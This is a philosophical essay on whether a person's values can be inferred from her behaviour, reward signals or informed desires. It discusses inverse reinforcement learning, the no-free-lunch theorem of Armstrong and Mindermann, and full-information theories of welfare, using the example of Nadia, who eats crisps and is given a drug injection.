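If a planner and a goal fit Nadia's behaviour, applying the planner to the goal reproduces everything she does. So no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour. The silly explanations are barely longer than that description, because each adds only a brief instruction, such as "score 1 for whatever she does". Suppose, with invented numbers, that her behaviour takes a million bits to describe and the instruction takes 100. The friend's explanation also has to specify such details as how weak her self-control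 is at each hour and which of her statements are sincere. If these take another 20,000 bits, the friend's explanation starts out vastly less probable than the silly ones, since on the usual version of the rule each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability.

Every sensible explanation has an opposite of about the same length. If the friend thinks that Nadia wants to stop but is weak-willed, the opposite is that she wants to carry on, and acts as a weak-willed person who wanted to stop would act. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same. The reversals do seem to add some length, and even ten extra bits would make the opposite about a thousand times less likely. But this only helps to choose between these two explanations, and the silly ones may be simpler than both.

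Other versions of the rule do no better. If the rule takes account of how long a program runs, the silly explanations are still among the simplest. Requiring the goal and the planner to be about equally complex excludes them, but it allows mixtures, such as a Nadia who acts by reflex on odd days and with perfect rationality on even ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove every step. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a contrived one the friend's explanation could be a single character. They therefore have to assume a language in which operations like reversing a sign are short, which is hard to object to. They also only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than the silly ones. Their main argument for this is that judgements about irrationality contain information about whoever makes them. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour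 in different ways, and people disagreed about which answers to Allais's choices were rational. The conjecture is plausible, but if it is false, simplicity would be more useful than they think.

The theorem concerns whether preferences can be identified from behaviour, not whether they exist. Nadia may have a definite wish to stop even if an observer could not infer it from the record. Nor does the theorem show that she has several sets of true preferences. Steiner claims that many models of a person are acceptable, but nobody accepts one in which Nadia hates everything she does. A strict behaviourist can ignore the theorem, because defining preference by choice already fixes the planner.

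### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

Most researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that tries to infer goals from behaviour, fix the planner in advance, meaning they assume how a person's goals lead to choices. They usually assume that people are noisily rational, choosing better options more often but not always. The probability of choosing an option *x* is then proportional to e^(β*u*(*x*)), where *u*(*x*) is how much the person values *x* and β is how reliably she picks what she values.

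Suppose Nadia chooses crisps over soup on three evenings out of four. Then *u*(crisps) − *u*(soup) = (ln 3)/β, or about 1.1/β. Her choices fit different values of β equally well. If β is 1, she values crisps more by 1.1, and if β is 0.1, by 11. If β is −1, she values soup more by 1.1 and tends to choose what she values less.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that ambiguity can remain even when the planner is right. For a noisily rational person, the ambiguity is small in the surroundings where she was observed, but it can be large elsewhere. Suppose a machine at work gives Nadia crisps half the time and soup half the time, and her use of it shows that an average result is worth 5 to her. Crisps might be worth 8 and soup 2, or the other way round, so someone choosing between them for her at home can't tell from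 this which to pick.

Skalse and Abate also show that a tiny error about how a person discounts the future, or about what her actions lead to, can lead an observer to infer a goal almost unrelated to hers. This can happen when large gains and losses nearly cancel out. Suppose eating crisps gives Nadia 1,000 units of benefit tonight and 1,015 units of harm next year. The crisps are worth eating if she counts next year's units at 98 per cent, which makes the harm about 995, but not if she counts them at 99 per cent, which makes it about 1,005. However, these results describe worst cases. A related result, about small errors in recording what a person does, depends on goals that barely distinguish between any options, and Skalse and Abate think real people are unlikely to have such goals.

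Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too construct a case in which a nearly correct model of a person leads to a badly wrong goal, but the person's oddities have to fall on exactly the actions in the record. If behaviour instead depends on goals in a sufficiently regular way, then on average

(error in the goal)² ≤ (2/*c*) × (error in the model),

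where *c* is larger the more sharply behaviour distinguishes one goal from another. Halving the error in the model then halves the limit on the squared error in the goal. This is a good reason to keep improving models of human error. It doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, however, because Hong and colleagues assume from the start that the true model and the data pick out a single goal.

Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021) that an observer who treats a systematically biased person as noisily rational can end up further from the truth about what she wants than one who ignores her behaviour and keeps his initial guess. But a bias can help an observer who knows about it. In one of their examples, a driver who plans far ahead changes lanes in the same way whether or not she likes speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, which reveals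 her preference.

Chan and colleagues used simulated people, whose goals they could set. They point out that if they had asked real volunteers to report their goals, they would have had to make assumptions about the biases in those reports before checking any inference against them. So experiments can show which method recovers a simulated person's goal, but not which recovers Nadia's.

Some researchers have tried to assume less. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes an attempt to learn the planner from data. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the harm from the approximation that made learning possible outweighed the benefit. In simulations from *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), estimates of what each player wanted became no better than random guesses when the programs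 started with almost no assumptions about which goals were likely.

Others make more detailed assumptions. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes errors to imperfect memory, though it concedes that its memory model is probably too simple to describe real people. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β vary with the content of each answer a person gives, since a bias may affect one answer and not the next. Better models like these could correct many mistakes about Nadia, but someone still has to decide which departures from her goal count as errors.

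### Assumptions about mistakes

Nadia's friend easily dismisses the idea that Nadia is trying to avoid crisps and failing every time. People constantly judge when others have made mistakes, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions because they are partly about what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

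An assumption can be reasonable even if no evidence can prove it. Everyone who expects bread to nourish them tomorrow assumes that the future will resemble the past, and they will find out if they are wrong about the bread. But if the friend has the wrong planner for Nadia and has adjusted the goal he attributes to her to match, his predictions may never fail, so he may never discover the mistake.

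People also tend to lack this agreement when they most need it. If the friend assumes that lasting regret shows a choice was a mistake, he will conclude that Nadia wants to stop. If he assumes that people generally do what matters most to them, he will conclude that she wants the crisps. Both assumptions are reasonable, and people use both.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply their approach to a drug injection. Suppose someone injects Nadia, and she then organises her life around the next dose. Perhaps her goal was always to have the drug once she had tried it, and she has been rational throughout. Or perhaps her goal never included the drug, and her planner stopped serving that goal after the injection. In the second case, Armstrong and Mindermann say the injection overrode her preferences, meaning that it put her in a situation where her own behaviour serves her goal badly.

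This definition describes well what most people would hold against whoever injected her, but we can't use it to show that they are right, because we have to decide what her goal is before applying it. The definition is also so broad that, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, failing to turn Nadia into a perfect reasoner would count as overriding her preferences.

A helper who is unsure about her goal and maximises expected value will still inject her if he sees even a small chance that a life on the drug would be extremely good by that goal, much as Steiner's cook served the strange meal.

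### Nadia's own word

Nadia's statement that she wants to stop is itself behaviour, so the theorem covers it too. To treat it as better evidence than the crisps, the friend has to assume that Nadia is sincere and knows what she wants. This assumption is often sensible, and it rules out the three silly explanations. It also requires little theory, because the friend need not know why Nadia's self-control fails.

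Relying on what a person says about herself works less well when her statements conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people reported different values depending on the order of the questions, and some changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. They conclude that one can't simply adopt a person's own assessment of her rationality, because it depends on her history and on how someone raises the question.

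A meta-preference, such as an instruction to ignore whatever she says at parties, is another statement with the same weakness. If she gives the friend the same instruction wherever he asks, he can reasonably follow it. But the theorem shows that he is still assuming she knows her own mind.

### Reward as evidence

An observer who could see inside Nadia's head would have more evidence than a record of her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his were even stronger. She calls, which means that both show their cards and the better hand wins. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that she will lose. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see which calculation it performed.

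Reading a program's goals from its code works only if the names in the code mean what they seem to mean. A brain has no such names, so someone has to work out which activity represents a goal and which represents a belief. One candidate for representing goals is the brain's reward signal, which trains people to repeat whatever set it off.

In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, John Wentworth and David Lorell note that people say things like "I thought I wanted it, but then I tried it and it was pretty meh". Someone who says this seems to be correcting a belief about her own values, so she must have had some evidence for the correction. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the evidence is reward. In their example, a person tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys it and concludes that he values it. He then learns that it consists of ant larvae and feels disgusted,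 which is evidence against that conclusion. But he knows that any insect in his mouth would disgust him, whatever his values were, so he partly discounts the disgust.

The same reasoning applies to Nadia's drug. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that she values some new experience. If she does value it, she has a 90 per cent chance of feeling a rush, and otherwise a 10 per cent chance. If she feels the rush, the probability that she values the experience rises to

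(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50 per cent.

But if the experience is an injection that causes a rush 90 per cent of the time whether or not she values it, the probability stays at 10 per cent, because the rush is evidence only about the drug, not her values.

The signal that teaches an animal need not be what the animal is trying to get, as de Font-Reaulx argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026). In a standard model of learning, a mouse that goes from situation *s* to situation *s*′ and gets a reward *r* updates its estimate of how good *s* is by

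δ = *r* + *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*).

If a sound that meant nothing to the mouse precedes cheese with a reward of 1, the prediction error δ is 1, and the mouse learns to value the sound. If the mouse is also trying to maximise the reward *r*, as theorists usually assume, the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces *r* directly. Many people who think about such a life do not want it.

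De Font-Reaulx argues that reward signals are evidence about what he calls basic value, a stable quantity that the mind estimates and tries to increase. He compares them to signals from the eye, which help someone judge how far away an object is but aren't what the judgement is about. On this view, a reward from a drug is like an optical illusion, which people can disregard once they know its source. People can also revise their estimates of basic value without any new reward, for example by wanting a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

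If this is right, Nadia's preferences about food and drugs could vary a great deal while her basic values stayed the same. That would be a good reply to the argument from changing environments, but it depends on someone being able to tell misleading signals from accurate ones. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that learning fails when the signals mislead systematically, as they would if a person's basic value were healthy eating but her reward signal responded to sugar. Nadia's crisps may be such a case. If her signals have favoured salt and fat all her life, they are equally consistent with her valuing tasty food and having learned this correctly, and with her valuing health and never having received accurate evidence about it.

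The theory also does not establish that anything in the world makes an estimate of basic value correct. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by the role it plays in motivation. He imagines a man called Kurt who tries to maximise holiness, and says one could fully explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing were holy.

### Which signals are errors

Readers of Wentworth and Lorell's essays raised a similar difficulty. Suppose someone loves singing but finds it meaningless while she is ill. One can say that she values singing and the illness is distorting her reward signals, or that what she values is singing while healthy. A reader argued that both descriptions fit the signals and that no evidence could ever distinguish them, because there is nothing apart from the signals for them to misrepresent.

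Wentworth answered that this is normal in science. On the usual statistical model, someone who knew the speed of every particle in a gas would still be slightly unsure of its temperature, yet temperature is a useful idea. The analogy is a fair defence of talking about values, but the uncertainty about temperature is tiny, while the reader's other example was people who disagree completely about whether to enter a machine that would give them perfect experiences. Wentworth allowed that two such people might have basically similar rewards and differ only in their prior assumptions. In saying so, Wentworth conceded to Armstrong and Mindermann that the reward record, like the record of behaviour, may not settle what someone values.

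Another objection is that calling a reward misleading may express a lack of endorsement rather than a discovery about values. Some drug users say the drug has hijacked them, while others say they like it. According to one reader, the difference is whether the idea of themselves pursuing the drug appeals to them. He gave the example of someone whose allergy pill makes her more and more tired. At first she blames the pill, but eventually she says that she's tired and to hell with work, and goes to bed. She knew the cause all along, but at some point she stopped treating the tiredness as interference and started treating it as what she wanted.

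People's beliefs about their values can also change their rewards. If Nadia decides she is someone who loves soup, she may start to enjoy it more, which confirms the belief. If she had decided she was someone who loves crisps, she might have confirmed that instead. As with choices that create preferences, there may be more than one stable result, and her reward record would then partly reflect which belief she happened to start with.

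Wentworth and Lorell propose a test for whether values are real and whether they have changed. They say a person has values to the extent that one can describe her reward signals more briefly by treating them as the product of a consistent set of values. They compare this to a strange object in a computer-generated video. The object does not exist outside the screen, but viewers can still learn about it because assuming a single object makes the pictures much easier to predict. If half the screen turns blue, viewers conclude that the television is faulty rather than that half the object has become a blue square.

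Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe a set of values and 10 bits to list each signal that doesn't fit (these numbers are again invented). If Nadia has had five unusual signals from a drug, one set of values and five exceptions take 150 bits, while two sets take 200. So the shorter description is that her values stayed the same and something interfered. If she has had 500 such signals over several years, the exceptions alone take 5,000 bits, and the shorter description is that her values changed. This fits how we talk about growing older or having children. It is less convincing for drugs, because a longer addiction doesn't seem to make the craving more truly the addict's own.

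One could avoid this result by adding a short note that the drug distorts her signals. Suppose the note takes 50 bits and gives the pattern of the distortion instead of listing each exception. The whole description then takes 150 bits. But one could instead write a note of the same length stating that the drug changes what she values, and it would predict the same signals. Compression can show that the drug makes a difference, but not whether to call the difference an error. The same problem arises with the rats that suddenly sought out salt when their bodies ran short of it. One reader preferred to describe them as having always valued a healthy balance, and Wentworth replied that this is right if it gives the shorter description.

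The test can count against the existence of values. Wentworth and Lorell admit that a person's reward signals might not compress well, in which case the sceptic would be right. But a good score wouldn't prove that the person has only one set of values, since two quite different sets might compress the record equally well. The result might also depend on what is recorded. In some of the experiments on drugs and food, the urge to get something increased while the pleasure from it did not, so a record of urges might compress into different values from a record of pleasure.

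Another reader imagined losing all reward signals and getting a controller for programming new ones. Most people would presumably try to restore their excitement at solving problems and their disgust at eating bugs, which suggests that they would still have values without the signals. Wentworth compared this to restoring a lost database from a temporary copy, which is useful in an emergency even though the database is normally the authority. That answer is reasonable when the signals vanish, but it helps less when they change. The teacher who began to gamble on his medication still remembers what he used to care about, and his new signals conflict with that memory. Someone has to decide whether to treat the new signals as the authority or use his memory to restore the old ones.

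### More than one place to look

All these proposals look for values in the reward signal or in whatever it is evidence of. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that some of people's values lie instead in how they divide up their options before evaluating them. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer believes or feels that she should keep meat and dairy apart. But when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she may choose a different meal than if she had asked "spicy or not?"

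One could object that Masha's question merely reflects values she used to have. Aronowitz replies that this would be true of a robot whose designers first chose its goal and then worked out the most useful way for it to divide up a maze, but people's divisions also come from language, habit and upbringing. In one study, French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to say that a new event had begun when someone changed direction, apparently because French tends to use a new verb there. Aronowitz concludes that these divisions are part of what a person values, since they influence her choices and can't be derived from her current rewards.

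The evidence shows that people divide up the world in ways that their present rewards don't explain, but it is harder to show that these divisions are values. Few would say, for example, that French speakers care more about turning corners. Aronowitz knows of no study that directly tests whether people's former values survive in how they divide their options, though she thinks research on memory makes it likely that they do.

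Aronowitz's case of Hamza is closer to Nadia's. He always picks the option he thinks is best for birds, but when he buys windows he compares only single and double glazing. He knows that visible coatings matter more for birds but doesn't think to ask about them. If this happens once, it seems natural to call it an oversight, because he would presumably be grateful for a reminder. If it happens all his life, Aronowitz would call him ambivalent about birds. She thinks he could resolve the conflict by paying more attention to birds or by caring less about them, whereas someone who identified his values with his rewards would say only his attention was at fault.

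Nadia may likewise get more pleasure from soup than from crisps, yet ask herself every evening only whether to open the crisps now or later. An observer with a perfect record of her reward signals would rank soup first. If Aronowitz is right, the observer would miss part of what she values, and Nadia could bring her feelings and the question she asks into line by changing either the question or how she feels about soup.

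## What a fully informed person would want

Nadia might find it easier to choose between changing her question and changing her feelings if she knew more about both foods. Many philosophers have built on this idea, arguing that what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew everything relevant, including what it would be like to live with each option. These full-information theories are mainly theories of welfare, but they include some of the most exact idealisations proposed.

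Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two examples of why information seems to matter. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but she doesn't know that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. A man has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tasted it. Sobel is a subjectivist, meaning that he thinks things are good for a person because she desires them. A subjectivist who counted only present desires would wrongly conclude that the marriage would benefit the woman and that the pineapple wouldn't benefit the man, so most subjectivists have counted informed desires instead.

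### Four idealisations

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered defining the good as what a person would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what having it would be like, and believed she could get it by choosing to. Nadia would have to know what crisps do to her body and feel in advance the crunch, the salt and the thirst afterwards. On this definition, the stronger her desire would then be, the better the crisps are for her.

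In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a procedure that people could partly carry out themselves. He called it cognitive psychotherapy, though no school of therapists uses it. A person with a desire repeatedly calls the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. The desire is rational if it survives. Suppose Nadia's aunt gave her crisps whenever she cried as a child, and Nadia still wants them when she is lonely. If she reminded herself on enough lonely evenings that crisps don't provide company, the desire might fade, and Brandt would call it irrational. If she did the same with the facts about salt and wanted crisps as much as before, he would call the desire rational.

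Peter Railton's version, from *Facts and Values* (1986), involves the actual Nadia and a second Nadia who is fully and vividly informed and makes no mistakes in reasoning. The informed Nadia considers the actual Nadia's situation, and what is good for the actual Nadia is whatever the informed one would want her to want. Railton separates them because they need different things. The informed Nadia already knows what is in a leaflet about salt, so she has no use for one, but she would want the actual Nadia to read it.

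David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) gives imagination the central role in defining value in general, rather than one person's welfare. Lewis holds that something is a value if people would value it after getting to know it as fully as imagination allows, and that to value something is to desire to desire it. Sobel points out that Lewis requires perfectly accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every fact. So Nadia might imagine a stroke perfectly without knowing how likely crisps are to cause one.

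These idealisations can give different results for the same person. Suppose Nadia knows that salt is bad for her heart. Even with a perfect forecast and any number of vivid reminders, her craving for crisps would be stronger than her desire for a healthy heart, though she wishes it weren't. Now suppose someone has also injected her with a drug, and she craves another injection every morning. She knows that the injections give her no pleasure and that she would feel no pain without them, and she hates the craving.

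| Idealisation | Crisps or soup? | Injection or none? |
|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick: what she would desire with a perfect forecast | crisps | injection |
| Brandt: which desires survive vivid reminders | crisps | injection |
| Railton: what an informed Nadia would want her to want | soup | none |
| Lewis: what she would desire to desire after fully imagining it | soup | none |

Sidgwick and Brandt ask what Nadia would desire, while Railton and Lewis ask about her meta-preferences. If she were glad to have both cravings, all four would favour the crisps and the injection. Sidgwick and Brandt can also disagree with each other. If her craving for crisps faded only after fifty reminders, Brandt's procedure would remove it, but Sidgwick's single forecast might not.

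The results for the drug depend on a craving that information doesn't change. Many people overestimate how much they will enjoy a drug, and a perfect forecast would change what they want. But the theory of incentive sensitisation implies that repeated use can make someone want a drug without expecting to like it. If that is right, that person may have no mistake for the forecast to correct.

Full-information theories generally rely on four assumptions:

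1. Giving Nadia information would have a definite effect on what she wants.
2. One person could have all the knowledge that the comparison requires.
3. The desires she would have after getting the information are a better guide than the ones she has now.
4. Someone who thinks that desires make things good has a reason to correct them.

Critics have attacked each of these.

### Different pictures of the same fact

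Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objects that the effect of a fact on a person depends on how she represents it to herself. He discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor who gets a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt recommends that the professor ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy. If the professor looks at photographs of the Pacific and a table of average temperatures in Massachusetts, he may well want to move, but if he looks at photographs of New England in autumn and a table of temperatures in California, he may want to stay. All the information could be accurate in both cases.

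Brandt's demand for vividness doesn't solve this problem. A close-up film of someone biting into a crisp and a film of a stroke ward may be equally vivid. Nadia could watch both, but someone would have to decide how long each should last.

The best reply is that we should choose the representation closest to having the experience. If Nadia needs to know what soup is like, imagining its taste is better than looking at a photograph, and we can judge this without knowing whether it will make her want the soup. This standard is fair for facts about experience but less useful for other facts. There is no experience of a 2 per cent risk of a stroke. If Nadia imagines the stroke, it will seem certain, and if she imagines a healthy old age, the risk will seem like nothing. She could imagine forty-nine healthy old ages and one stroke, but she would have to give them all equal attention, which is difficult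 when the stroke is vivid.

Velleman's objection therefore matters most when a choice involves small risks or distant events. It matters less when every fair way of presenting the facts would lead to the same choice, as with the spoiled soup, which Nadia would probably not want whichever accurate films she saw.

### Knowing every life from the inside

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argue that nobody could have all the knowledge these theories call for. If it matters what a life is like for the person living it, anyone comparing lives needs first-hand knowledge of each. Imagine comparing Nadia's actual life with one in which she grew up on soup and never tasted a crisp. Three ways of getting the knowledge suggest themselves:

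- **By report.** She could read a detailed account of the other life. But she would learn about the taste of soup to someone who has never had crisps without ever tasting it that way herself.
- **By living one life after the other.** If she lived the life with crisps first, she would later eat soup as someone who remembers crisps. Sobel's example is a first kiss. After many kisses, nobody can have another one as a person who has never been kissed.
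- **By selective amnesia.** She could live each life with no memory of the other, and then recover both sets of memories. Each experience would then be unspoiled. But if she judged each life while living it, her two verdicts might conflict. If she waited until she remembered both, she would be judging from a third point of view, which she never had in either life. She might look back on her delight in plain soup as a wine critic looks back on the sweet fizzy wine she loved at sixteen.

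Sobel adds that the limitations these theories remove help shape people's capacity to value things as they do (quoted in Murphy 1999). A woman who can have only one career may care about it in a way that someone who remembers a thousand careers cannot. According to gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, which summarises Sobel's argument and the replies to it, Sobel also suggests that a perfectly informed judge might go mad, or despise us so much that it wished us dead. Gwern dismisses this as treating an ideal judge like a human being. But in these theories the judge is supposed to be Nadia, so it seems fair to ask what so much knowledge would do to her.

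Defenders mostly reply by requiring the judge to know less. Gwern thinks that Sobel's argument works only if the judge must never make a mistake, a standard that no one applying any moral theory could meet. In a master's thesis that gwern discusses, Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Murphy suggests that a theory that requires less information might escape the objection. Anton Tupa goes further and doubts that knowing what something is like matters much for evaluating it. This is hard to believe about food, since no description of a fig can fully replace tasting one.

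One reader of gwern's summary imagined two people who each live for a day. Alice spends hers reading a good book, and Bob spends his being beaten up by angry baboons. The reader found it obvious that Alice's life was better and concluded that lives can be compared. Another reader replied that anyone can tell that a program whose only instruction is "halt" will halt, although Alan Turing proved that no method can tell this for every program. This reply defends Sobel well, because a theory that defines a person's good by such comparisons has a problem if some of them are impossible. But a relative choosing Nadia's dinner needs only easy comparisons between foods she knows well.

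A third reader thought that the theory doesn't have to rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness doesn't have to classify every head. If some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some the other, the two lives may be incomparable. This seems right, but it means we can't expect full information to produce a complete ranking.

Lowering the standard of full information works less well in the drug case. Before the first injection, Nadia has never felt the craving. Afterwards, she may be unable to consider a life without the drug as calmly as she once did. If the theory lets her judge without first-hand knowledge of one of these states, it leaves out much of what her earlier and later selves disagree about.

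Even if an informed Nadia could exist, Railton's theory requires her to want something on behalf of a Nadia who knows much less. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the informed self can't want the actual person to want something if that desire would be irrational for her, which depends on how she could come to have it. What the informed self could reliably tell her therefore limits what it can reasonably want for her. Suppose the informed Nadia knows that a certain grey fungus is safe and tastes better than anything else. If the actual Nadia could learn this only from a stranger in the woods, she would be foolish to want to eat it. The informed Nadia would then know that the actual Nadia would love the fungus, but couldn't reasonably want her to want it.

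Rosati also doubts that Nadia should defer to her informed self. The theory starts from Nadia's current motivations, but she also has to decide what kind of person to be. Suppose she would like to be someone who hardly thinks about food. With more information, she might still love crisps. Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals are part of her motivations, so the theory can take them into account. This is a good answer for Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who already has an ideal that opposes his craving. It is less useful for the teacher who gambles while on his medication, because the drug may have changed his ideals too.

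### When information distorts desire

Allan Gibbard raised a different worry, that vivid information can distort what people want. Suppose Nadia repeatedly watches a close-up film of what happens to soup in the stomach. The film is accurate, but it puts her off soup for a month. Few people would conclude that she had never really wanted soup.

The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* similarly argues that Brandt confuses conditioning, in which repeated associations change a desire, with reasoning about whether to have it, and that his procedure would at best separate psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. Nadia's disgust at the film illustrates the problem. Her desire for soup fails Brandt's test in the same way as a desire for crisps that came from a kind aunt, although only the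 desire for crisps seems to involve any confusion.

The book also objects to Brandt's attempt to stay realistic by counting a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure would actually diminish it. The objection is that "would" already makes this hypothetical, so he hasn't distinguished what would actually happen from what could conceivably happen. This seems unfair, since a sugar lump would dissolve in tea and a pebble wouldn't, even if nobody ever puts either in a cup.

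One reply to Gibbard is to allow only relevant information. The inside of a stomach seems irrelevant to whether Nadia should have soup, but her arteries, which she can't see either, seem relevant. This may be because damage to her arteries could lead to something she already wants to avoid, such as a stroke, while digestion leads to nothing she minds. On this standard, information is relevant only if it shows how an option affects things she already cares about. That explains why the film shouldn't count, but it also excludes information that would give her entirely new concerns, as a first taste of pineapple might.

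Railton's theory offers a better reply. The informed Nadia may be disgusted by soup, but she knows that the actual Nadia won't be watching the film at dinner and will enjoy the meal, so she can want the actual Nadia to want the soup. This reply works for any side effect of information, as long as the informed Nadia still cares about the actual one.

Brandt and Lewis can't use this reply, which is a particular problem in cases of addiction. Vividly imagining a needle may set off an addict's craving, just as seeing one can. If Nadia has been off the drug for a year, imagining the injection in perfect detail could revive a desire that had nearly gone. She would then be better informed about what the drug is like, but her revived desire wouldn't necessarily be a better guide to what she wants.

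### Why idealise?

David Enoch's challenge, in *Why Idealize?* (2005), would remain even if someone could inform Nadia perfectly and without side effects. He compares a person's desires to a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has a reason to make sure the battery is charged, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be right, even with a weak battery.

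Someone who thinks soup is good for Nadia regardless of what she wants can explain why her desires need correcting, since informed desires are a more reliable sign of what is good. A subjectivist can't give this explanation, because they think her desires make the soup good for her. Enoch thinks subjectivists face a dilemma. If they count actual desires, they have a natural reason to do so but get too many cases wrong. If they count idealised desires, they get more cases right but have no good reason to idealise.

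Enoch considers several reasons subjectivists might give for idealising. Idealised desires may better fit our judgements about what benefits people, but many different theories could do that, so he thinks a theory needs something else in its favour. Subjectivists could also point out that people ordinarily try to imagine an option more fully when they are unsure whether it would be good for them. Enoch answers that people do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, that there is an independent fact to discover. He concedes that his argument is much weaker against subjectivists who openly propose to revise ordinary thinking about value. This is a large concession, because Sobel notes that Brandt, Railton and Lewis all offered their theories as roughly that kind of revision.

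Sobel's own answer is that informed desires have something independent to track, namely what each option is like. He imagines a careful test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. To make sure she responds only to the flavours, the testers clean her palate between them, make sure she is equally hungry for each one, and vary the order. They can run the test without knowing or caring which flavour will win, and without believing that any flavour is best for her regardless of what she likes.

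Similarly, the woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, which isn't the one she would get. Sobel concludes that an informed desire is more truly a desire for its object, and that people mean something like this when they say they didn't "really" want something. He adds that anyone rigging a theory to get the answers they wanted would be unlikely to choose full information, because nobody knows much about what a fully informed person would want.

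Enoch also argues that actual desires are the natural starting point for subjectivists. Railton, in a passage quoted in Raibley's *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (2013), says it is "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to think that what is good for a person might fail to engage her. Enoch thinks this concern supports counting what engages her now rather than what would engage a better-informed version of her. Sobel replies that a parent who says "try it, you might like it" isn't imposing anything alien on a child. Similarly, a visitor who asks local people where to eat isn't alienated from their recommendations, even though he doesn't yet want any dish they mention. Enoch rejected this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

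Sobel's answer is convincing for the examples of pineapple and unsuitable husbands. It gives subjectivists a reason to correct ignorance without first deciding what is good for people. But it doesn't justify every correction people want to make. For example, Sobel's account doesn't determine how hungry the taster should be, and her favourite flavour may depend on her hunger even if she knows exactly what each flavour is like.

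The answer also gives no reason to set aside Nadia's craving for the drug. She knows what the injection is like, so by Sobel's standard she wants the injection as it really is. If the craving is not what she really wants, there must be some other reason, such as that she disowns it.

### Counting the desires people have

Some subjectivists accept Enoch's challenge and stop idealising. Their main difficulty is explaining the cases that made information seem necessary. They can explain the pineapple by counting future desires. If the man eats it, he will want more of it while he is eating, and getting it will benefit him. Similarly, the woman in Sobel's other example would satisfy one strong desire by marrying, but living with her husband would frustrate many others. Eden Lin develops an approach of this kind, on which whether something benefits a person depends on her attitudes in the life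 in which it happens, not on those of an idealised version of her.

Donald Hubin, whom Sobel also discusses, counts only what people actually want for its own sake. When someone gets what she thought she wanted and is disappointed, he takes her disappointment as a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. If Nadia orders a soup expecting it to be spicy and it turns out bland, on his view what she really wanted was something spicy.

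These replies deal with desires based on ignorance but not with addiction, because an addict may crave the next dose for its own sake and know exactly what she will get. Heathwood addresses such cases by counting only desires for what a person finds genuinely attractive, and ignoring mere dispositions to pursue things. He imagines a smoker who gives up for a month and craves cigarettes almost constantly. At every moment the smoker does what he most prefers in the behavioural sense, so a theory that counted such preferences would imply that he had a good month. The smoker would call the month terrible, and Heathwood can agree, because the smoker found only the cigarettes attractive. Giving up may still be good for him in the long run.

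Heathwood applies the same distinction to Parfit's addict. He thinks the man, as Parfit describes him, probably has only a disposition to take the drug, so satisfying it doesn't benefit him. If the drug did appeal to the man, and its effects continued to appeal to him, Heathwood would say the man benefits, even if he wishes he weren't addicted. The case has none of the usual harms of addiction, so Heathwood compares it to introducing someone to a new food or hobby that they come to love.

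The craving that the theory of incentive sensitisation describes, which psychologists call wanting, is harder to classify because it seems to have some features of each of Heathwood's two kinds of desire. It differs from Quinn's disposition to turn on radios because the drug can have an intense pull on the addict. But Heathwood also describes attraction as viewing something with pleasure or enthusiasm, and an addict can feel the pull without either.

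Heathwood could use his account of pleasure to answer this. He thinks that being attracted to something while believing one has it is taking pleasure in it, though he says his theory of welfare doesn't depend on this. If he is right, someone who gets no pleasure from an injection isn't attracted to it while she is having it. Many desire theorists hold that getting something benefits a person only if she still desires it when she gets it. Together, these claims imply that the addict's injections don't benefit her, however much she craved them beforehand. This is probably the right result, and we can reach it without imagining her fully informed. But the argument makes benefit depend on pleasure in practice, so someone who thinks people can benefit from achievements they don't enjoy will doubt it.

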